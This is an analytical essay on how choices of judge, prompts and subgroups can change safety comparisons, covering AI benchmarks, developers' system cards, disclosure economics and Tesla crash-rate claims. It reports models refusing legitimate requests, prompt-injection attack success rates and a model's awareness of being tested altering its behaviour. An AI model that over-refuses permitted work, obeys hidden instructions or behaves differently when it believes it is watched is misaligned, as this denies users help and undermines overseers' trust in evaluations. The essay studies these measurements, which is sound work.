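A developer can also choose what a safety test counts as unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared the effect of this choice with the effect of choosing the prompts. They used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each has its own prompts and its own scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and its threshold for calling a response unsafe. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, making 25 versions of the test, and ran 13 small open models on all of them. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed that same answer, so differences between the scorers couldn't come from differences in the answers.

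The benchmarks' scorers differed widely. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as a failure, while JailbreakBench counts only answers that give specific harmful details.

Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points for changes of scorer and 9.9 points for changes of prompts. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, so the result isn't firm, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

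A stricter scorer can raise every model's unsafe rate without changing the models' order, so they also compared the rankings. They left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this comparison because it hardly distinguished between the models. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest. Two models that other developers had modified to stop them refusing always ranked among the four least safe. The rankings in between varied much more. One finance model moved by nine places depending on the prompts and scorer, and a medical model and another finance model each moved by six.

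The benchmarks also agreed much more about some kinds of harm than others. For each kind, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking was much more similar to its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than to another benchmark's privacy ranking. A developer therefore has more to gain from choosing which benchmark to report if it wants to claim a lead on privacy than if it wants to claim one on fraud.

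Even small changes to the judge's instructions can matter. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Half asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall judgement. Half described the judge as an expert, and half gave it no role. Each of the four combinations had three different wordings. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied all 12 to six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. (Sonnet was also one of the six.) Four of the 12 sets gave these unsafe rates for three of the models:

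| Instructions to the judge | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role, first wording | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Claim by claim, expert role, second wording | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Claim by claim, no role, third wording | 35.1% | 26.6% | 19.4% |
| Overall judgement, expert role, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% |

Sonnet looks safer than GLM-5 in the first three rows and less safe in the last. DeepSeek V3 had the highest unsafe rate of all six models under every set of instructions, with rates from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording. On average, a model's rate varied by 13.4 points across all 12 sets, and by up to 10.8 points among three wordings of the same type.

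DeepSeek's figures also show the risk of comparing rates from different sources. Its 13.3% in the second row is half of GLM-5's 26.6% in the third. A developer who compared these two figures could reverse the ranking of the two models, although no single judge in the experiment did so. Readers could not detect the reversal unless both reports included the full instructions given to the judge.

When the same judge scored every model, the models' order was much more stable than their unsafe rates. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, which means that two sets of instructions typically ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs among the six models differently. MiniMax M2 had the lowest unsafe rate, or tied for it, under all 12 sets, but its first place is less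 secure than this suggests. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the instructions in about half of the samples.

The sensitivity was also concentrated in copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Judges may disagree about whether a paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful, but a developer could remove much of the disagreement from the results by leaving copyright out.

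Changing the prompts while keeping the judge can reverse a comparison too. *AIR-BENCH Live*, the successor to a 2024 test, used the same judge for the English prompts of both versions. On the 2024 prompts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 0.81 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.68. On the new prompts, they scored 0.62 and 0.63. Each developer could truthfully cite the version on which its own model scored higher.

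Judging by these experiments, a developer can probably do little to raise a model from the bottom of the ranking if the same test is used for all the models. A model that complies with most harmful requests will look bad under almost any reasonable choice of prompts and judge, and one that refuses nearly all of them will look good. A developer with a model in the middle has more to gain, and may gain more from choosing the judge than from choosing the prompts.

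These studies measured how much results vary among options that researchers had picked for other reasons. None observed a developer choosing in its own favour. A developer could have more room to change the result if it wrote dozens of judge instructions and kept the one that gave it the best result, but would have less if it had to use a standard public test with its original scorer.

### Whether readers can assume the worst

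An economist might reply that selective reporting shouldn't fool anyone, because a reader who sees that a table omits the privacy results can assume they were bad. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) discusses this kind of persuasion, with examples such as a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less to own than another. If buyers always assume that a seller is hiding bad news, the seller gains nothing by hiding it.

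Economists call the full version of this argument "unraveling". Suppose five developers have run the same test, everyone knows that they have, and their unsafe rates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. If none of them publishes, readers can only assume the average, 10%, so the developers with 2% and 6% do better by publishing. Readers then expect an average of 14% from the three that remain silent, so the developer with 10% publishes as well. That raises the expected rate of the last two to 16%, so the developer with 14% publishes. Only the developer with 18% is left, and readers can infer its rate even though it hasn't published.

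The argument depends on readers knowing that the results exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have any. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and readers can't tell which of them did. A silent developer may then have nothing to hide. The three with the lowest rates still publish if they have results, but the other two don't. Readers should now expect a silent developer's unsafe rate to be

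(0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 14% + 0.1 × 18%) / 0.7 = 11.7%.

The first term covers developers that never ran the test, and the other two cover those that hide rates of 14% and 18%. A developer that found a rate of 18% can therefore stay silent, and even readers who reason perfectly will estimate its rate at 11.7%.

Whether readers can tell that a result is missing depends on the subgroup. If a public benchmark has ten fixed categories and a developer reports its overall score, readers know that ten category results exist and can be suspicious when one is missing. They can't know whether the developer also divided the prompts by length, ran a private test, or rewrote the judge's instructions several times. A developer who examined 20 subgroups and published only the one with a lucky lead therefore looks the same to readers as a developer who examined only that subgroup.

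Companies also stay silent about safety too often for silence to show that a result is bad. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. It also suggests a seemingly innocent reason to say less, since publishing risks could increase a company's exposure to lawsuits. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that unraveling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying less about safety risks.

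Readers may not be suspicious enough of missing results, even when they have good reason to be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted the other players' reactions accurately. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports seldom get such feedback, since omitted results usually stay unpublished.

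## What AI developers publish in their safety reports

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's own safety tests comes from its system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released them on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews that card heading by heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the main headings match those of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. That earlier card gives a good idea of how much a reader can check.

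### What the tests consist of

The basic safety test sends the model one harmful request at a time. The requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. A separate test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same areas and languages. It measures how often the model refuses when it should help.

To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so the models being compared may not receive identical prompts. The newest of these tests, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If a model behaves well in 85% of the 160 conversations, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and larger if conversations from the same scenario tend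 to have similar results.

On its Transparency Hub, a website with short summaries of the cards, Anthropic (2026) gives the size of several other tests:

| Test | Material | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests | 61 harmful and 61 permitted requests, 10 runs each | Claude only |
| Harmful computer tasks | 112 tasks | Claude only |
| Election requests | 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests | Claude only |
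| Political even-handedness | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | Claude only |
| Hidden instructions, shared benchmark | Up to 15 attempts by the attacker | Claude and rivals |
| Hidden instructions, trained attacker | 54 scenarios, 200 runs each | Claude only |

In the last two tests, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan trained the attacker in the last row against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, that attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts against the older Claude Haiku 4.5, but in fewer than one in 1,000 against the new Haiku 5.5. Some of that improvement may reflect the attacker's training on the weaknesses of older models. Most of it is probably real, because the attack success rate also fell on the shared benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, from 83.2% to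 7.1%.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* groups its tests into four categories: requests for forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model answered the same prompts once, a developer would have to discard about a third of them to reverse that result.

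A lower unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean less danger. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so when Astra fails to refuse a harmful request, it may give a more useful answer than Sol could have.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Anthropic's tables on harmful requests cover five Claude models and no competitors' models. Developers are more willing to name competitors when they measure capability. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI compared Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on capability benchmarks, and that Astra led on most of them.

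Safety comparisons for open-weight models can have equally narrow baselines. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models for classifying content, it compared their safety with that of the gpt-oss models it built them from. Outsiders can download such models and run the missing comparisons, which is harder for a company's private test.

Where rivals do appear, the prompts may differ. Anthropic generally takes other companies' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. Its chart for the shared benchmark of hidden instructions shows a further problem. Anthropic didn't test three Chinese models (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3) on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. For Haiku 5.5, those were much the hardest:

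| Kind of task | Attacker's success within 15 attempts, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |
| Overall | 7.1% |

If these three kinds of task make up the whole benchmark, screen tasks must account for between 15% and 29% of it, since no other share could produce 7.1% from those three rates. Without them, Haiku's overall rate would fall to between 0.2% and 4.0%. The fair comparison is between that lower rate and the overall rates of the three Chinese models, which leave out screen tasks. Using Haiku's 7.1% instead would make the Chinese models look better than they should, so the omission puts the company that made the chart at a disadvantage.

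### A comparison that depends on where people use the model

Anthropic tests each model in two settings. One is the API, the service that other companies use to build Claude into their products, without any added instructions. The other is the public website claude.ai, where the model follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes advice on safety. The single-request test gives these unsafe rates for Fable 5.1 and the model released before it, Opus 5:

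| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 5.33% | 3.66% | +1.67 |
| claude.ai | 0.47% | 1.46% | −0.99 |

Each model is safer in one setting. An overall winner therefore depends on how much each setting counts. If claude.ai has a share t, the difference is

1.67(1 − t) − 0.99t,

which is zero when t is about 63%. With equal shares, Opus 5 is safer, at 2.6% against 2.9%. If claude.ai counts for 80%, Fable 5.1 is safer, at 1.4% against 1.9%. Anthropic avoids the problem by reporting the two settings separately, but anyone quoting a single figure has to choose one.

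In other tests, too, the ranking of models differs between the API and claude.ai. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of cases on the API, the lowest of five models, and in 100% on claude.ai, the highest of four, though the differences from recent models are within the margin of error. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views less often than Sonnet 5 on the API (41.4% against 45.7%) but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%), where Anthropic's system prompt includes a request for even-handedness.

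Pooling the two settings could even produce a full reversal. Fable 5 has a lower unsafe rate than Sonnet 5 on the API (3.06% against 3.33%) and on claude.ai (0.46% against 0.80%). Suppose somebody counted failures in real use, and 90% of Sonnet's requests came through claude.ai but only half of Fable's. Sonnet would then fail on 1.1% of requests and Fable on 1.8%. (Real requests would also differ from the test prompts, and the published figures leave out the extra filters that Anthropic applies to its products.)

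Adding the harmless requests could also change the result, as it did for the invented permissive and cautious models. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. If answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one count as equal errors, Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors than Opus 5 whenever less than about 5% of all requests are harmful, which could easily be the case in ordinary use.

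Even on the API, the models may not have been tested on the same mix of prompts. Fable 5.1 has a margin of error of 0.73 points there, while the other four models have margins of 0.15 to 0.21. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the API sample includes about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and roughly 26,000 from Fable 5, while the claude.ai sample includes roughly 28,000 from Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference beside the table. If the smaller sample has a larger share of hard policy areas or languages, that accounts for some of the 1.67-point gap. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, which is more than twice Fable 5.1's margin of error.

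### Areas that got worse behind a steady total

System cards report results for individual categories that go against the overall result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (late September 2026) calls its performance on the standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal substances.

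Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results in long conversations on the API as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but Fable 5.1 did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. So two releases in the same month each did worse on surveillance than an older model, while the summary reported little change overall.

Reviewers at Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when someone presented the request as an academic exercise. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced these problems. The earlier Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic wrote that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed this, and that it was working on the training of future models. The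 claude.ai system prompt doesn't apply when people use a model through another company's product, so that company would have to write its own.

The illegal-substances result shows how much a single category can contribute. It accounts for most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on single requests, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Suppose each of the 16 policy areas has the same number of prompts. To contribute more than half the gap, or 0.84 points, an area with a sixteenth of the weight needs a gap of more than 13 points. Leaving that area out would reduce the overall gap to less than 0.9 points:

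(1.67 − 0.84) / (15/16) = 0.89.

A developer could make Fable 5.1 look nearly level with Opus 5 by leaving out the illegal substances category, even while reporting the other fifteen in full. This would put Fable 5.1 ahead only if that category accounted for more than the entire gap between the models. The other two areas also contribute to the gap, by smaller amounts, which suggests that it doesn't.

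Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail intended to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. The graders were deliberately strict and counted many such answers as failures, even when the model discouraged drug use. A grader who considered these answers sound public-health advice would report a smaller gap, so part of the regression may come from how harm was defined.

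Agents, which are models that act on a computer rather than only answer questions, also show a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate security work most often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

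In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz points to a steeper fall in OpenAI's results. The score on one test dropped from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz thought 99.8% was too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI hadn't described exactly what it measured. Without that description, readers can't tell which users the change affects, or whether a few similar prompts account for all of it.

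### When the tests change between releases

Anthropic changed its list of harm categories for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the model's system card, the company added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged two categories of child abuse into one.

None of these changes looks unreasonable, but each can move the average. If every category counts equally, splitting one in two doubles its subject's weight relative to the other categories, and merging two into one cuts their combined weight in half. Adding a difficult category lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. A model that scores 99% in each of 15 categories and 83% in a new one falls from 99% to 98% overall.

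Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of the harmful requests, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. By September, Fable 5.1 was at 94.67%. The test changed between these results, so they can't show that the unsafe rate rose nearly sevenfold, from about 0.8% for Opus 4.6 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that results for previous models differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Within a card, Anthropic gives updated figures for the older models, so those comparisons are much better than comparisons between cards.

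The Fable 5.1 card also introduced the new influence-operations test, and the reason seems sound. Covert campaigns often involve work that looks ordinary, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the retired test covered fewer of these tasks. But the grading became stricter at the same time, and partial help towards a harmful goal now counts as harmful. A lower score on the new test could come from the broader scenarios, the stricter grading or the model. Only running the older models on the new test can separate the model's effect from the effects of the test changes.

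In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked after it improved the isolation of the test computers. It added seven others, upgraded the program that checks for cheating, and used eight runs for every model. It then retested Fable 5.1 and three older models on the revised version. Removing the broken tasks could still favour one model, but to do this deliberately, Anthropic would have needed to know how each model had done on them.

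Developers also commonly replace a test when it is saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets a nearly perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added harder safety assessments in February. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the problem was more serious, because Anthropic had acknowledged that models were saturating its tests and then relied largely on judgement. He wrote that if a model passes every test for a property and people still doubt that it has the property, they need better tests.

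Child safety looks saturated in the simplest format. On the API, all five Claude models in the Fable 5.1 card gave harmless responses to at least 99.9% of single harmful requests. If two models have exactly the same rate in a category, dropping it widens the overall gap between them but leaves the same model ahead, as does dropping individual prompts on which they agree. A reader can therefore check a claim of saturation fairly easily if the developer publishes the category's last scores. Replacing the category with a harder one could change which model is ahead, because the models may not be equally good at the new prompts.

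It also matters whether a test existed during the model's training. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training. If a test existed then, training may have improved the model's score on that test more than its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

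### Shorter summaries show different subgroups

A full card can run to more than 200 pages, and many readers will see only a summary. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic chose to cover political even-handedness and honesty in its safety summary of Sonnet 5.5, but election integrity and agent safety in its summary of Haiku 5.5. Both summaries also cover catastrophic risks. A customer choosing between the two models would find detailed results on honesty for Sonnet 5.5 and on election requests for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic directs readers to the full cards, which contain more detail.

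Some of these choices are unfavourable to the new model. The summary for Opus 5.5 includes results on disordered eating, where it gave harmless responses on the API slightly less often than Opus 5 (95.64% against 96.89%). The Sonnet summary reports that the model stuck to its beliefs under pressure less often than Sonnet 5.

The launch announcement for Opus 5.5 is more selective. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) opens its account of safety by reporting the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated situations, then says the model resists hidden instructions better than Opus 5. The card published the same day reports that the model ranked last at refusing malicious requests. Both claims can be true because the audit covers a much wider range of behaviour, but a buyer worried about criminals using the model would find the card more useful.

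### Innocent and self-interested reasons

There is no documented case of an AI developer deliberately choosing subgroups to reverse a safety comparison. Published safety comparisons have reversed between settings, and models have regressed in particular areas, but the developers reported these results themselves. For example, Anthropic published a table in which its new model, Fable 5.1, had the highest unsafe rate of five, which a company determined to hide bad news would be unlikely to do.

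Developers have ordinary reasons to leave tests and prompts out of their safety reports. Tests with human experts cost much more than automated ones. Anthropic used only automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge for Haiku 5.5 because it judged the model to be well behind the most capable ones. Publishing prompts that got a model to help with a weapon would give them to attackers, and publishing any prompts makes it easier to train later models on them. Some tests are also irrelevant to some products, such as a test of operating a computer through its screen for a model that can't process images.

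But a developer could give the same reasons to hide a bad result, calling a test saturated, outdated or too dangerous to publish after seeing that its model had done badly on it. Commercial pressure and the fear of lawsuits are both motives for doing this, and the low rate of disclosure among the 13 companies in the transparency index described earlier gives them ample opportunity. Rerunning old models on a new test doesn't show whether this has happened, because the reader would also need the new model's result on the old test.

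Critics have found gaps even in the longest cards. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal workings suggested that this awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

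That omission could make a comparison misleading, because a model's overall rate of misbehaviour depends partly on how often awareness influenced it. Suppose, using invented rates, that both models misbehaved in 1% of the transcripts in which awareness influenced them and in 5% of the others. Mythos 5.2 would then misbehave in 3.3% of all transcripts and Opus 5 in 3.7%, although neither was safer than the other in either subgroup. Mythos 5.2 would look better only because awareness of being tested influenced more of its transcripts. Publishing a separate misbehaviour rate for each subgroup would show whether anything like this had happened. But the subgroups would be defined by the models' own responses, so a difference between them wouldn't prove that awareness was the cause.

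## Driver-assistance and driverless-car crash rates

Unlike chatbots, which testers can give the same prompts, driving systems on public roads almost never face the same mix of streets, weather and other drivers. These conditions affect crash rates, so splitting the results by an ordinary property such as road type can fully reverse a comparison, without anyone contriving the subgroups. Cars usually crash less often per mile on freeways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians. A system used mostly on freeways could therefore have a lower overall crash rate than one that is safer both on freeways and on other roads.

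### Autopilot and road type

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. It also published rates for Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From July 2018 to March 2021, the Autopilot rate was 43% lower on average.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of this gap was due to road type. Goodall works at the Virginia Transportation Research Council and declared no conflict of interest. Tesla hadn't published mileage by road type, so Goodall used data from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Those drivers drove 93% of their Autopilot miles but only 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall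 treated as freeways. To account for the difference in risk, Goodall used a separate study of about 3,500 American drivers, who had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

If the freeway crash rate is 1, and the two kinds of driving are equally safe on each type of road, the expected overall rates are

- Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

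Road type alone would therefore make manual driving look 1.59 times as dangerous as Autopilot. In Tesla's figures, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower, which makes manual driving look about 1.75 times as dangerous (1 ÷ 0.57). Dividing 1.75 by 1.59 to adjust for road type gives 1.10, which means a crash rate about 9% lower with Autopilot. Goodall, who standardised each quarter's rates separately, got 10%.

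On average, the gap shrank without reversing. But the reported ratio varied between 1.46 and 2.35 from quarter to quarter, and the adjustment reverses the comparison when the ratio is below 1.59, as it was in two of the 11 quarters. In the last quarter of 2019, for example, Autopilot had 32.6 crashes per 100 million miles against 47.6 for manual driving, but 52.6 against 48.3 after the adjustment. Because the method assumes that other roads are 2.01 times as risky for both Autopilot and manual driving, Autopilot would have been worse on both types of road in that quarter, which is a full reversal. Tesla didn't publish the number of crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the reversal was due to chance.

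The result also depends heavily on which crashes count. Goodall's table of the American drivers' crashes allows the same calculation with other definitions:

| Crashes used to compare the roads | Crash rate on other roads, relative to freeways | Adjusted Autopilot rate, relative to manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe, including all airbag crashes | 1.83 | 15% lower |
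| Severe or reportable to police | 2.01 | 9% lower |
| All, including minor ones | 3.38 | 30% higher |

Goodall chose the third row because it seemed closest to Tesla's own definition, a crash that sets off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla wrote that this covered nearly any crash above about 12 mph. The first row sounds even closer but is based on only about nine crashes, and the last row includes many minor collisions that Tesla wouldn't have counted. Autopilot's safety advantage disappears if other roads are 2.3 times as risky as freeways, which isn't far from the 2.01 Goodall used.

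Comparing crash rates on the same type of road still leaves other differences. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla owners are also concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, and few are young drivers, who crash most. Goodall found that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported rates by about 11%, which matters for comparisons with the general public but not for this one.

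### The Autosteer dispute

In January 2017 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that Teslas had almost 40% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed per mile after they received Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida, and the finding received wide publicity.

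NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage behind these rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research company that said it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, sued for the data under the Freedom of Information Act and received them in November 2018. It published its analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

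To calculate the two rates, NHTSA needed to know each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla had instead supplied the last known mileage before installation and the first known mileage afterwards. Where the two were equal, the mileage at installation was clear. Where they differed, NHTSA left out all the miles in between. For many cars there was no earlier reading at all, and NHTSA counted no miles before Autosteer for them, but it still counted their crashes:

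| Mileage records | Cars | Before Autosteer: crashes / million miles | After Autosteer: crashes / million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 | 64 / 52.8 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 | 45 / 63.2 |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | 46 / 78.4 |
| Neither reading, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer from the start | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | 32 / 41.5 |
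| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 / 0.1 | 5 / −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 / 64.8 | 192 / 235.9 |

(The negative mileage comes from 11 cars for which NHTSA subtracted a reading from zero.)

Eighteen of the 86 earlier crashes, about a fifth, therefore had no matching mileage, which pushed up the rate before Autosteer. In the first two rows, which have mileage for both periods, the combined rate fell from 1.05 crashes per million miles before Autosteer to 0.94 after, a drop of 11% rather than almost 40%.

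Even that figure is uncertain, because the cars in the second row drove about 58 million miles between their two readings. The crash rate in that row rose by about 60% if all those miles came before Autosteer, but fell by 77% if they all came after. Quality Control Systems found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with little recorded mileage before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA's method exaggerated the earlier rate more than the later one.

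In the first row, the only one without this problem, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. This partly reverses NHTSA's result, in a subgroup that the company chose because its records were complete.

But the smaller set doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes. It contains 13% of the cars, which may not have been typical. The ratio of the two rates has a 95% interval of roughly 1.04 to 2.4, so the true rise could have been very small. The set also leaves out any cars that were scrapped after a crash before they could get Autosteer, which makes the earlier period look safer. The later rate covers all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

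Quality Control Systems wrote that it couldn't judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its statistical model, a car was less likely to have an airbag crash the further it had driven, which makes little sense unless crashes took cars off the road or the data were wrong. The company also pointed out that NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same model and year that never got Autopilot, which would have helped to separate Autosteer's effect from other changes over time.

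By May 2018, before the data came out, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". Quality Control Systems asked two NHTSA officials to discuss its findings, but neither responded.

### Tesla's current claims

Tesla's recent safety claims are about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said a car on FSD was ten times safer, but the calculation included Autopilot, which added a lot of easy highway driving. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and now claims FSD is about seven times safer than the average American driver.

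On 28 May, Reuters (2026) published an investigation of these figures, for which 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method. The largest error was comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes only if they set off an airbag or similar restraint, but the federal figures covered crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters with only airbag crashes in both groups, the ratio fell from ten to about three. He warned that even this didn't show FSD to be three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. If the same correction applies to Tesla's current claim, that ratio falls from seven to roughly two.

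Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because those crashes are closest in severity to its own major collisions. But according to Reuters, the same federal data also identify crashes in which airbags deployed, so a closer match was available.

Separate figures for highways and other roads don't solve the problem. Tesla found no federal breakdown by road type that matched its own, so it split the national crash rate in the proportions it saw among manually driven Teslas. The resulting "U.S. average" for highways is higher than the rate for those Teslas, but it assumes the same split between road types, so it can't show whether the split is different for other cars.

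The average Tesla is also newer, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, went further than Benedetti and concluded that Tesla's November figures had too many holes to show anything useful.

Tesla considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct than the one with the national average, and it has published much better data for it. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its case for approval in Europe, gives crashes and miles by road class for January to October 2025 in North America. Tesla says it checked the data over several months with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. These are the crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, per million miles:

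| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD | Manual, with safety features | FSD lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Other main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% |

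If FSD had the same mix of roads as manual driving, its crash rate would be 0.26, and its advantage would fall from 61% to 48%. As with Autopilot, some of the advantage came from easier roads. But FSD had a lower crash rate on all four road types, so it would still do better than manual driving under any mix applied to both.

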